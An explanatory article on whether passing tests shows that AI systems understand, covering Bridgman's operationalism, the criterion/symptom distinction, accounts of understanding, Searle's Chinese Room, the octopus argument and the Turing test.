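# Operational definitions of machine understanding, and why passing a test may not show that a system understands

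## What an operational definition is, and why one was wanted for understanding

The question of machine understanding is whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system understands the things it deals with, such as a language, a photograph or the motion of a falling stone. Nobody can observe understanding directly, in a machine or in a person. Researchers who want an answer therefore choose something they can observe, usually a test, and count a pass as understanding. The test then serves as an operational definition, which defines a concept by the procedure for detecting or measuring it. Operational definitions make a vague question answerable, but they have a well-known weakness. A system can satisfy the procedure without having whatever people had in mind when they chose it.

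For most of AI's history, the field did not need a criterion for understanding, because nearly everyone agreed that machines lacked it. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, recall a general agreement that AI systems did not understand their data the way people do. Face-recognition software, for example, could match a face without any notion that faces belong to bodies. Language models ended that agreement. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numbers a computer adjusts step by step to reduce its errors in predicting text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. In a 2022 survey, 480 researchers in natural-language processing answered whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a nontrivial sense.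 51% agreed that it could, and 49% disagreed. The models of 2022 are obsolete, but the question was about what is possible in principle, and a better model does not settle that for people who would not accept the same evidence of understanding.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the continuing dispute to disagreement about what understanding requires, more than to disagreement about the facts. Researchers have a similar problem with the word "intelligence". For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers from fields that included linguistics and neuroscience. Generalisation, adaptability and reasoning drew the most agreement as criteria, and 29% of respondents regarded the systems of the day as intelligent. The 16.2% who named building intelligent systems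 as a research goal were more likely to say so, so the answers may have depended on more than the criteria. These definitions matter because people rely on such words when they decide how far to trust a machine with driving, diagnosis or the care of the elderly.

Machine learning researchers already had a possible criterion for understanding in the way they test their systems. Developers adjust a model on one set of examples, the training data, and then score it on examples they kept back, the held-out test data. They do this because a system that has merely stored its training examples will do well on those and badly on anything new. Success on cases outside the training data is called generalisation. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes machine learning as depending on this one trick of splitting the data. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with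 a scoring rule, which lets people rank rival systems.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that current methods reach about 99.87% on MNIST, an early benchmark made up of images of handwritten digits, but few people would conclude that a system that reads digits understands numbers. Later language benchmarks had more ambitious names. GLUE stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation. It and its successor, SuperGLUE, test such things as whether a system can tell if one sentence follows from another, or if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Mitchell and Krakauer point out that names like this one assume that doing well takes humanlike understanding, so GLUE's name introduced a definition of understanding that nobody had argued for.

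Some researchers do state theirs openly. *Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026), which sets out a programme for machines that store knowledge and reason over it, ties the word to five measurable tests. A machine understands a statement to the degree that it can:

- check the statement against its constraints and what it already holds, and give a reason for the verdict;
- connect the terms to entities and relations it has on record;
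- derive consequences by steps that someone can trace back to the premises;
- act on the statement by running the computations its terms call for;
- delimit its knowledge, by reporting how complete, current and certain it is and refusing questions outside it.

By the programme's definition, a machine that passes all five tests understands, and there is nothing further to ask. The programme expressly does not claim that such a machine is intelligent in any wider sense. Alan Turing made a comparable move in 1950, when he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a conversation game. A century ago, physicists and philosophers argued over whether a similar definition of length was a strength or a cheat.

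### Bridgman and the measurement of length

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every known gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to keep inventing new ways to measure them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). Einstein's work also influenced him. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, without asking how anyone would check. When Einstein asked, he found that whether the events are simultaneous depends on the observer's motion. Bridgman thought physicists should have foreseen this possibility, and he wanted a habit of mind that would keep them from being surprised in the same way again.

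As a remedy, Bridgman (1927) proposed in *The Logic of Modern Physics* that we define concepts by what people do when they apply them, instead of by supposed properties. A concept, he wrote, "is synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". To measure the length of a house, for example, you lay a rod against it, mark where the rod ends, move the rod to the mark and repeat. The length is the number of times you laid the rod down. This is impractical for a large piece of land, so a surveyor measures one base line with a tape, sights distant points from its ends, and calculates the remaining distances from the angles between beams of light. The calculation assumes that light travels straight and obeys Euclid's geometry. For the Moon, you use no rod and infer the distance from the time light takes to go there and come back.

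Bridgman called the first kind of length "tactual" and the second "optical". He accepted that, by his principle, two sets of operations make two concepts, and strictly each should have its own name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* labels them "length-1" and "length-2". Physicists keep the single word because the two procedures give the same number, within experimental error, wherever both can be used. Bridgman accepted this only as a practical excuse. Better instruments might one day show that the numbers differ, and in regions where nobody can carry out any of the operations, the word has no meaning.

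Bridgman's view is a useful caution for anyone reading AI scores. A benchmark made of short English passages tests a system only on short English passages. Treating the score as a measure of how well the system follows a long conversation extends the word "understanding" from one procedure to another without checking that it still means the same thing.

Taken literally, though, the principle has consequences that are very hard to accept. L. J. Russell pointed out in 1928 that if a ruler and a triangulation yield different concepts of length, then so do two rulers, two people with the same ruler, or one person using it on two occasions. Green, in *Operationism again*, considers this objection decisive because the principle leaves nothing for two measurements to agree about. A thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure round the belly may both read 37, but the match means nothing because they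 don't measure the same quantity. By the same reasoning, a system that scores 90% on two benchmarks of understanding has scores on two different concepts that share a name. The philosopher Carl Hempel added that a science with a new concept for every procedure could never reach the simple, unified account of nature that science aims for.

A related objection, which matters more for machine understanding, is that a method of measurement cannot be wrong if it defines the concept. Suppose a program passes a reading-comprehension test without any access to the passages. A strict operationalist has to say that the program comprehends them, since comprehending is defined as passing. Almost everyone else would say that the test was bad, but that judgment requires an idea of comprehension that is wider than the test. Donald Gillies made the general point about measurement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's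 article on operationalism concludes that asking whether a method is valid makes sense only when the concept means more than the method.

By 1938 Bridgman conceded that the line about synonymy went too far when taken out of context. A milder version of the idea survived, mostly in psychology. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, defined hunger operationally as the time since the animal last ate. He needed a number he could control, and he never denied that hunger is also a feeling. Green reads such operations as fallible signs of what they measure, just as high blood pressure can indicate anger without defining it. Most of what is now called an "operational definition" is of this kind, so the word "definition" is used rather loosely.

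### Criteria and symptoms

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrated the difference in the Blue Book, notes he dictated to students in Cambridge in 1933 and 1934. He imagines a doctor who says that a man has angina, meaning here an infection of the throat. Asked how he knows, the doctor might say that a particular bacillus is in the man's blood. If medicine defines angina as the inflammation which that bacillus causes, this answer gives the criterion, and "a man with the bacillus has angina" is a tautology. The doctor might instead say that the man's throat is inflamed. That is a symptom, which doctors have learned from experience to associate with the bacillus, and "a man with an inflamed throat has angina" is a hypothesis that could turn out false.

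For tests, the contrast is between a constitutive criterion and an evidential one. If a criterion is constitutive, having the property consists in meeting it. Meeting an evidential criterion only makes it more likely that the property is present. The objection about bad tests is therefore legitimate only against an evidential criterion.

Wittgenstein also noticed that doctors often never decide which phenomena are criteria for a disease and which are symptoms, and that they may redefine a disease by an old symptom when it suits them. He thought this need do no harm, and it doesn't as long as the criterion and the symptom occur together. A teacher who marks a comprehension exercise has little reason to ask whether the mark is comprehension or a sign of it. But an engineer can deliberately build software that earns the mark without comprehending.

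### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, describe two such programs. Each takes a number of seconds and returns the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of observations: how far an object fell in one second, in two seconds and so on. Given a time, it finds the row and reads off the distance. EQUATION has no table. It computes

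d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second per second near the Earth's surface. That gives 4.9 metres after one second, 19.6 after two and 44.1 after three. The formula ignores air friction, so for real objects it tends to give distances that are too large. LOOK-UP's entries already have the drag of the air in them, because they record what happened. On the same assessment LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

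Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who disagree about which system understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark treats the score as a constitutive criterion, meaning that understanding consists, wholly or in part, in performance on the assessment. LOOK-UP scored 83 and EQUATION scored 76, so Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP understands better. Dr Decode treats the score as an evidential criterion, meaning that it is only indirect evidence of understanding. Dr Decode chooses EQUATION because it contains the relation between time and distance (double the time and the distance goes up fourfold), while LOOK-UP's table contains at best some numbers from which somebody else could work the relation out. The two scientists don't disagree about the facts, since both know the scores and can read the code, and running the same assessment again would produce the same scores.

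Dr Benchmark still has a good reply, which is to test both programs on a different time, such as 2.5 seconds. EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, but LOOK-UP has no entry for that time if its table goes up in whole seconds. As Chen and colleagues note, a view on which understanding is purely a matter of performance can still favour EQUATION, as long as performance includes generalisation to new cases. LOOK-UP's score of 83% depended partly on which times the examiner picked. Suppose that all of its misses, 17 in every 100, come from times that are absent from its table. Then an assessment in which half the times are absent would lower its score to 50%. EQUATION's errors come from air resistance and have nothing to do with the table, so its score need not change much, and the ranking would reverse.

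The natural reason to prefer the second assessment is that it separates a program that can handle any time from one that has stored answers for a few. Anyone who prefers it for that reason has begun to treat the score as evidence of something wider. Dr Benchmark can accept this and still equate understanding with performance by saying that the wider thing is itself an ability, that of giving the right distance for every time, including those nobody will ever ask about. That position seems reasonable, but it means that no finite list of questions constitutes understanding any longer, and that the original 83% is only evidence of it.

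Chen and colleagues think that most researchers already work this way in practice, whatever the names of the benchmarks suggest. When a system scores well on a set of abstract puzzles, researchers credit it with general reasoning, not just the ability to solve those puzzles. They often don't make clear whether by general reasoning they mean a broader ability or something in the system's internal workings.

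### "Does S understand T?"

Some of the disagreement over the two programs disappears once the scientists say exactly what they are asking about. Chen and colleagues propose phrasing every question about machine understanding as "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the target, the thing it is supposed to understand.

Whether either system understands T depends first on what T is. If T is how far this kind of object falls through ordinary air at the listed times, LOOK-UP has a strong case, since its entries come from real falls. If T is how distance depends on time when gravity acts alone, EQUATION has a much better case. If T is falling objects in general, including feathers and parachutes, neither has a good case. Even a perfect record in a vacuum would leave open whether to credit EQUATION with understanding falling objects in general or only medium-sized objects falling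 in a vacuum.

S slides about just as easily. Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which people specify it, and each has a human counterpart. (The transformer, in the first row, is the network design behind most language models.)

| What S is | A question about machines | A similar question about people |
|---|---|---|
| Base system: a type of model, before anyone has trained one | Do transformer-based language models understand language? | Do human beings, as a species, understand language? |
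| Trained system: one particular model, frozen after training | Does GPT-3.5 understand English? | Do graduates of a certain language institute understand English? |
| Embedded system: a trained model with access to tools, the internet or human guidance | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems when a person prompts it through the steps? | Do graduates with pencil and paper understand first-order logic? |
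| Distributed system: the model and its helpers as one unit | Do GPT-4 and the person prompting it, together, understand logic problems? | Does the scientific community understand consciousness? |

Evidence about a system at one level may not apply at the next. If one trained model fails at a task, that is weak evidence about its type, because another model of the same design with more or better training might succeed. A model that gets long multiplications wrong on its own may get them all right with a calculator, in which case the embedded system can multiply but the trained model cannot. Commercial products make the levels harder to distinguish, because what looks like a single model may pass each query to one of several, and outsiders often cannot see which. Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers may then have to attribute understanding to whatever level they can examine.

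In the 2022 survey question, S was fairly definite, since it meant some model of any size that learns from text alone. But T was natural language "in some nontrivial sense", which could mean English grammar or knowing what a tickle is. Mitchell and Krakauer use the tickle as an example because a language model can use the word but has never had the sensation. Two researchers might have agreed about every model in existence, yet answered differently because one thought of grammar and said yes while the other thought of tickles and said no. Even with S and T fixed, "understands" still needs a meaning, and Chen and colleagues find four things that people have wanted it to mean: having the right internal model, the right abilities, the right causal history, or the right kind of experience.

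## What understanding is taken to consist of

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports two differences that philosophers have drawn between understanding something and knowing a fact. Understanding is usually harder to acquire. You can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, even if you know almost nothing else about rain. The thing understood is also usually a structure whose parts depend on one another, such as quantum mechanics or the American Civil War. Even a small event has some structure. To understand why the coffee spilled, you connect the spill with the knee that knocked the table.

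Facts are also easier to pass on than understanding. If someone tells you that the next train arrives at 4:15, you know it too. But if a teacher who understands type 2 diabetes explains it to a class just as clearly, some of the students will be able to repeat the explanation without seeing how its parts are related.

The line between knowing a cause and understanding is less clear. The philosopher Bradford Skow gives the example of someone who knows that a strip of litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid, but doesn't understand why it did, because they have no idea how acid turns it red. Stephen Grimm objects that this standard would rule out most everyday understanding. People understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, though few could describe the mechanism. The sensible answer is that understanding comes in degrees, so the cook understands a little and a chemist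 understands more. Asking whether a system understands is therefore incomplete without specifying how much, or compared with whom.

Woodward (1997), writing about scientific explanation, gave a way to describe what the chemist has more of. A good explanation shows that an event was to be expected in the conditions that held, and it also shows how the event would have changed if the conditions had changed. It lets you answer what Woodward calls "what if things had been different" questions. Take the electric field near a long, evenly charged wire:

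E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where E is the strength of the field, λ the charge on each metre of wire, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant of nature. Double the distance and the field halves; double the charge and it doubles. Physicists derive the formula from the force between two point charges, and a student who can follow the derivation can also work out the field of a wire bent into a ring, which the formula does not cover. Another student who has only learned the formula will give the same answers about straight wires, but understands less.

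Alison Hills breaks understanding why into a list of abilities. Suppose that q is the reason why p. In Hills's own example, it is right to give money to charity (p) because we owe help to the very needy (q). Someone who understands why p can:

- follow another person's explanation of why p;
- explain why p in their own words;
- conclude that p from the information that q;
- give q as the explanation when told that p;
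- draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, where the reason is slightly different;
- give the right explanation in a similar case, where the thing to explain is slightly different.

You might accept on a friend's word that giving is right because we owe help to the needy, with only a vague sense of how the reason relates to the conclusion. With a good memory you could still manage the third and fourth items, and perhaps fake the second. The last two are harder to fake because nobody has told you the answers. These two matter most in a test of understanding, though the examiner has to choose a "similar case" that is different enough that memory isn't sufficient, but not so different that even a person who understands may fail.

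Sullivan argues in *Understanding* that these abilities do not set understanding apart, because ordinary knowledge involves the same kind of ability. For instance, you know that a traffic light is red only if you would also have got the colour right had it been green. This matters to philosophers who want to know whether understanding is a kind of knowledge, but less to an examiner, who has to find out whether the abilities are there in either case.

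### Understanding as compression

In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld compares students cramming for a logic exam with their teacher. Just before the exam, the students may be able to recite more facts about logic than the teacher can, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps. The teacher has not memorised the derivation but can rebuild it from a few basic facts and rules. Wilkenfeld proposes that understanding is this kind of ability, so that one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller, accurate representation.

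To measure how small a representation is, Wilkenfeld borrows the idea of minimum description length from statistics. To describe some data D, you state a hypothesis H about its pattern and then describe whatever the hypothesis leaves open. The best hypothesis is the one that makes the total length

L(H) + L(D given H)

as small as possible. A string of a thousand digits that alternates between 0 and 1 takes a thousand symbols to write out, but you can replace it with "alternates, starting with 0". If ten of the digits broke the pattern, you would add a list of ten positions, and the description would still be much shorter than the string. A hypothesis that fitted every digit by quoting the whole string would save nothing.

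Wilkenfeld's notion of understanding covers both what someone can produce and how much they have to store to produce it. A test score measures only the first. A fellow graduate student of his once memorised an entire proof in order to write faster in an exam. If he had forgotten even one trivial step in the middle, he would have been lost, whereas an experienced logician would have worked it out again. But as long as neither forgets anything, they hand in the same proof and get the same mark.

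An obvious objection is that some compression is useless. If a proof contains a run of similar symbols, a quick rule for that run will shorten the description without helping anyone follow the proof. Wilkenfeld replies that the account concerns persons, and that hardly anyone would store a proof that way, though it would suit a computer. This reply makes the account harder to apply to machines. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the weights of a language model (the numbers that training adjusts) as a lossy compression of the training data, which makes language models seem like natural candidates for understanding. By Wilkenfeld's reply, however, the compression would also have to be of a sort that people find useful. It might be better to use a requirement that doesn't mention people, such as that the compressed version must yield right answers about new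 cases, which a rule for a run of symbols will not do.

### Abilities, models, history and experience

Chen and colleagues discuss four things that people have wanted "understands" to mean. They treat abilities and internal models as the core accounts, and history and experience as requirements that a person can add to either. They don't argue for any one view. What a benchmark score shows about understanding depends on the view.

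| View | What a test would have to detect | What a benchmark score can be |
|---|---|---|
| Ability-based: understanding consists in what the system can do | Success across the whole range of cases that the ability covers | Part of what understanding consists in, and evidence of the rest |
| Model-based: understanding consists in having the right internal representation or algorithm | The representation itself, and whether the system uses it | Indirect evidence |
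| Added requirement of history: the model or ability must come from contact with the target | Where the training data and past interactions came from | Evidence about the ability, but almost none about its origin |
| Added requirement of experience: the system must have the relevant feelings or sensations | Subjective experience, for which there is no widely accepted measure | Evidence about the ability, and very little about experience |

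The ability-based account fits how the field already tests its systems, and it has a precedent in Wittgenstein, who held that the meaning of a word is its use. On this view, understanding "bottle" is being able to use the word properly in different contexts, whatever is going on in the head. But it is hard to infer an ability from a performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because the wording of the question confused her. A language model may fail the same test because it cannot produce answers in the required format. So a system can score low despite having the ability being tested, or high without having it.

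Model-based accounts avoid some of this by looking for a cause of the performance. They also explain why one person can understand more deeply than another who gets the same marks. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation yield Kepler's laws of planetary motion, so a model that contains Newton's laws is deeper than one that contains only Kepler's. But a model seems worthless if it doesn't affect behaviour. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain has been shown to encode Newton's law of gravitation but who regularly misapplies it. Few people would say that this person understands the law. For this reason, a common definition of a world model requires an internal representation that both preserves the structure of part of the world and affects behaviour. The second condition looks like an ability-based requirement within a model-based account. The two kinds of account may be closer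 in practice than they look, because ability-based accounts also depend on a view about the right model. Anyone who designs a test of new cases needs such a view to decide which features of a case matter.

A program that sorts photographs and labels one "class 949" is the simplest illustration of the requirement of history. To find out what the label is about, you would ask what the training pictures showed and what the people who labelled them had in mind, which was strawberries. A harder case is an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex over many sessions. Another Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that sessions with her would have left the system in exactly the same internal state. If you think the system understands the first Alex but not the second, you would have to consult the record of its sessions to justify that view, because its answers and internal state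 would be the same for both.

Philosophers have had the same argument about people. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader whose history book is full of errors about the Comanche, and whose dyslexia happens to turn each error into a truth. Kvanvig holds that the reader can come to understand the subject this way, because the resulting beliefs are accurate and fit together. Duncan Pritchard and others reply that nobody can come to understand the world by such a fluke. A practical version of this disagreement arises in AI, where developers often train a model partly on text that other models have written. This can improve the model's performance, but it puts more steps between the model and the things the text is about.

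The philosopher Stephen Turner illustrates the role of experience with a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother means that the girl lacks an experience that goes with understanding the word, not that she has the vocabulary wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest a weaker reading, in which understanding love consists in having a good internal model of it, though experience may be the only way to build that model. Experience would then be part of how the understanding came about, and a system that got the same model another way might not need it.

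### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument that performance is not enough. Imagine someone alone in a room who cannot read a word of Chinese. Slips of paper with Chinese questions arrive, and a rule book tells the person which characters to send back. To a reader outside, the replies look like the work of a fluent speaker. Set out in steps, the argument is:

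1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, then anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The person in the room runs the program.
3. The person does not understand Chinese.
4. So running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle concluded more generally that programs manipulate symbols by their shape (syntax), and that no amount of this produces meaning (semantics). He was arguing against the view that a mind is a program, and did not conclude that machines cannot understand. He said that a brain is a kind of machine, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers would also understand.

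The systems reply rejects the first premise. It holds that the person is only one part of what runs the program, like the processor in a computer. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of person, rule book and notes, and a part need not have every property of the whole. On this view, the S in "Does S understand T?" is a distributed system, and Searle's answer covers only one of its components.

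Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book, do all the work in their head and leave the room. The whole system is then inside the person, who still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't either. Defenders of the reply reject that inference. A laptop can run an old console's game by imitating the console in software, even though the laptop's word processor cannot play the game. Similarly, the memorised program might amount to a second set of abilities in the same head. Asked what the Chinese conversation was about, the person would give a sensible answer in Chinese but could not answer in English. Searle found it absurd to call this second set of abilities a mind, because it has only rules for which symbols follow which, while the English speaker knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers.

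The systems reply seems right that the person's failure to understand does not, by itself, show whether a larger system, or a second one in the same head, understands. But the reply shows only that Searle hasn't proved his conclusion, not that the system understands. Much also depends on what is in the rule book, which the story leaves vague. A supporter of the model-based account can agree with Searle if the book is a list of stock answers, but should hesitate if following it involves keeping a detailed record of who did what to whom and working out what would happen next.

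Chen and colleagues suggest another reason the story persuades people. A Chinese speaker has an experience in conversation that the person in the room lacks, and this may be part of why we credit the speaker with understanding. If so, the argument assumes, more than it proves, that understanding requires experience.

### The octopus and the grounding of symbols

In 1990 Stevan Harnad turned Searle's worry into a question about how symbols get their meaning. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would find that every definition leads only to more symbols. For the symbols to have meaning, some of them must connect with something outside the dictionary, such as the sight of a horse. Harnad called this the symbol-grounding problem.

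Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this to language models in 2020. Two castaways on different islands write to each other along a cable on the seabed. An octopus of enormous intelligence listens in, works out which messages tend to follow which, and after a while begins to answer in the place of one islander. Small talk goes well. Then the other islander asks for help in fighting off a bear, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer, because it has never had access to the things the words refer to. The argument behind the story is roughly this:

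1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form (marks or sounds) and something outside language, which for Bender and Koller is what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. A system trained only on text receives only form.
3. Form alone does not determine what it is related to.
4. So a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller make the octopus hyper-intelligent to block the reply that a cleverer learner would succeed. Their bear example is less convincing now, however, because language models give usable advice about such emergencies. Their training text includes what many people have written about bears and sticks, while the octopus had only two islanders to listen to. This doesn't refute the argument, which is about what is possible in principle, but it does mean that nobody can point to failures like the octopus's as the sign that meaning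 is missing.

In reply, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill deny the first premise. They hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and text contains many such relations. No one has seen justice, a prime number or a quark, yet people mean something by those words. Ellie Pavlick treats the third premise as an empirical question, to be settled by examining whether a model's internal representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to supply.

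Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen accept that words need a history linking them to the world, and argue that language models' words already have one. You can refer to Napoleon without having met him because you belong to a community that uses his name, and the chain of use leads back to people who did meet him. A language model learns from text that members of this community wrote, so its word "Napoleon" may refer to him in the same way. Critics answer that the link has to run through the system's own senses and actions, or that a system has to intend to communicate before its words can refer to anything.

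This reply is persuasive about reference, but referring to something requires little understanding of it. Many people can use the word "quark" to refer to quarks while understanding almost nothing about them. The octopus could likewise refer to bears, because it picked up the word "bear" from islanders who knew what bears were, but it still couldn't have helped anyone fend one off. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore give good reason to think that a model's words refer to things, but leave open how much the model understands about those things.

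The second premise no longer describes the leading systems very well either. Many current models also take in images and sound, and some can take actions. An agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it has received feedback from the world on its use of the word "delete". Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the octopus argument, but they add that such feedback mostly reaches the model as more text, and changes its weights only if developers train it further on the episode. They know of no experiment on whether taking such actions changes how a model represents the words.

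### Must understanding be true, and must it be conscious?

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding has to be true to the facts. The answer determines whether phlogiston theorists, who explained burning by the release of a substance that does not exist, understood burning to any degree. Those who say understanding need not be true often point to the many useful falsehoods in science, such as frictionless planes and perfectly rational agents. Catherine Elgin compares these to a paint sample that is slightly off the real shade but still gives a good idea of it. Michael Strevens thinks the falsehood only indicates what can be ignored. The ideal gas law sets the long-range forces between molecules to zero, which is harmless because those forces make no difference to the behaviour the law explains. On either view, an examiner who marks only for numerical accuracy will sometimes penalise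 understanding, as happened when EQUATION lost marks for leaving out the air.

Philosophers used to distinguish firmly between understanding something and feeling that you understand it. The feeling is a bad guide. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly wrong. More recent writers have revived the idea that understanding involves conscious experience, though they emphasize imagination rather than the "aha!" feeling. Suppose you learn that the Sun has 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth, and then see a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Something improves when you see them, and a being without conscious imagination might miss out on it. It is hard to say whether the improvement is in your experience or in what you can now do, such as guess how far away to put the peppercorn, which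 a test could detect.

### Where the debate stood in 2026

The 2026 surveys agree on little beyond the need for better questions. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the field as deeply divided, and conclude that neither "stochastic parrot" (Bender and others' name for a system that strings words together without meaning) nor "full understander" fits the evidence. They think the philosophical dispute is partly about what words mean.

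Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, are more willing to take sides, and reject two common arguments against understanding in language models. The first is that a system trained only to predict the next piece of text cannot contain anything as sophisticated as thought. They answer that evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet has produced animals that defend territory and form friendships. The comparison shows that a simple objective doesn't rule out complex processes, but it doesn't show that any given model has them. The second argument is that a model that fails at a task must lack the capacity being tested. Keller and Eisenmann reply that cognitive capacities come in degrees, even among people, so a failure may only show that the model has less of the capacity. By the same reasoning, passing a test may only show that the model has some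 of it.

Lin distinguishes functional understanding from human-like understanding. Functional understanding is roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and Lin thinks language models have a substantial amount of it within limited domains. Human-like understanding depends on a body and on experience. Lin argues that language models lack it because they have no body, do not keep learning while in use, and have no stable internal state. Two of those three reasons depend on how developers currently build the systems, so they could stop applying. The distinction is still useful because it lets people who disagree about whether experience is essential agree on what a system can be trusted to do.

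Chen and colleagues would choose an account of understanding to suit the purpose. If an AI system is a tool, performance is probably what matters, and the ability-based account is enough. For researchers who study a chess program to learn how it wins, what matters is its internal model. If the system is someone's therapist or companion, its history with that person and whether it feels anything may matter much more.

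## The Turing test and the lookup-table objection

The mathematician Alan Turing hoped to avoid choosing among accounts like these. His 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* opens with the question "Can machines think?". Turing thought it absurd to base the answer on what people commonly mean by "machine" and "think", since an opinion poll could then settle it. He decided to "replace the question by another" that he could put "in relatively unambiguous words" (quoted in *How and Why ChatGPT Failed the Turing Test*, 2023). The new question was how well a machine would do in a guessing game. Turing wrote mostly about thinking, but he had understanding in mind too. He compared the game to an oral examination, which examiners use to find out whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

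### The imitation game

Turing introduced the game with two human contestants, a man and a woman. An interrogator in another room exchanges written messages with both, knows them only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's part.

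In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) treat that comparison as the pass mark, so a machine passes if interrogators identify it no more often than they identify the man. Most other researchers use a simpler rule. A machine and a person both claim to be human, and the machine passes if interrogators pick out the person no more than half the time.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. People have mistaken this forecast for the test's pass mark. In 2014 the organisers of a contest at the University of Reading relied on it when they announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving of its limitations.

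### A definition or a piece of evidence

Turing claimed only that winning the game was sufficient for thinking, not that it was necessary. He accepted that a machine might think in a way very different from a person's and lose for that reason. He therefore did not define thinking by the game, although he can be read that way. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, objects that such a definition would make the test infallible, so nobody could ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether one that failed was just unlucky. Critics made the same complaint about Bridgman's definition of length.

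The philosopher James Moor argued in 1976 that Turing could not simply replace the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game, because if the question is too meaningless to discuss, nobody can judge whether the game is a suitable replacement. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) illustrates this with a different replacement, a test of whether machines can compute square roots to any precision. People would rightly object that this has little to do with thinking. The imitation game is interesting only because winning it seems connected with thinking, and Moor concluded that a win is inductive evidence of thinking, which later evidence could strengthen or overturn.

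An interrogator who reasons this way first infers from the machine's good answers in the game that it would also have answered other questions well, and then infers that it is intelligent, because intelligence best explains that general ability. Douglas Stalker replied to Moor that a better explanation is that the machine is following a program. But the two explanations are compatible, since following a program might be how a machine is intelligent, much as the firing of neurons is how a person is. To rule out intelligence, you would have to say something about what kind of program it is.

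### Dennett's defence of the unrestricted test

Daniel Dennett gave the best-known argument that a pass would be strong evidence of thinking. In a 1985 essay that Shieber quotes, he called Turing's test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" and defied anyone to improve on it. His argument depends on how much a system must know to hold an unrestricted conversation. For example, the interrogator might say that a committee refused a group a permit for a parade because "they advocated violence", and ask who "they" are. The answer is the group, but if "advocated" is changed to "feared", the answer is the committee. The grammar is the same in both cases, so you need to know something about parades and the people who authorise them.

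People have more knowledge of this sort than anyone could list, and the interrogator may ask about any of it. Dennett therefore assumed that nothing could win the game without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. He called this the quick-probe assumption. If a city has a symphony concert, a Rembrandt on display and a professional match on a day picked at random, a traveller can reasonably conclude that it has much else to offer. Similarly, a few unpredictable questions can reveal broad competence, provided nobody has prepared for those particular questions.

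The assumption also depends on an interrogator who can probe freely and does so. In 1972, physicians read transcripts of conversations with people and with PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient, and had difficulty telling which were which. Because they were reading transcripts, they could not ask follow-up questions. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that began in 1991, at first limited each conversation to one topic, which the contestant chose. Dennett's argument gives no reason to be impressed by success under such restrictions.

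### What happened when people played the game

ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, is the standard reason to worry about human judges. It imitates a psychotherapist by searching what you type for key words from a ranked list. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so if you type "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA may ask what else comes to mind when you think of your father. It also changes "you" to "I" so that it can turn your sentence into a question. When it finds no key word, it returns to something you typed earlier or uses a stock phrase. Block describes a version that took two hundred lines of code. Even so, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private.

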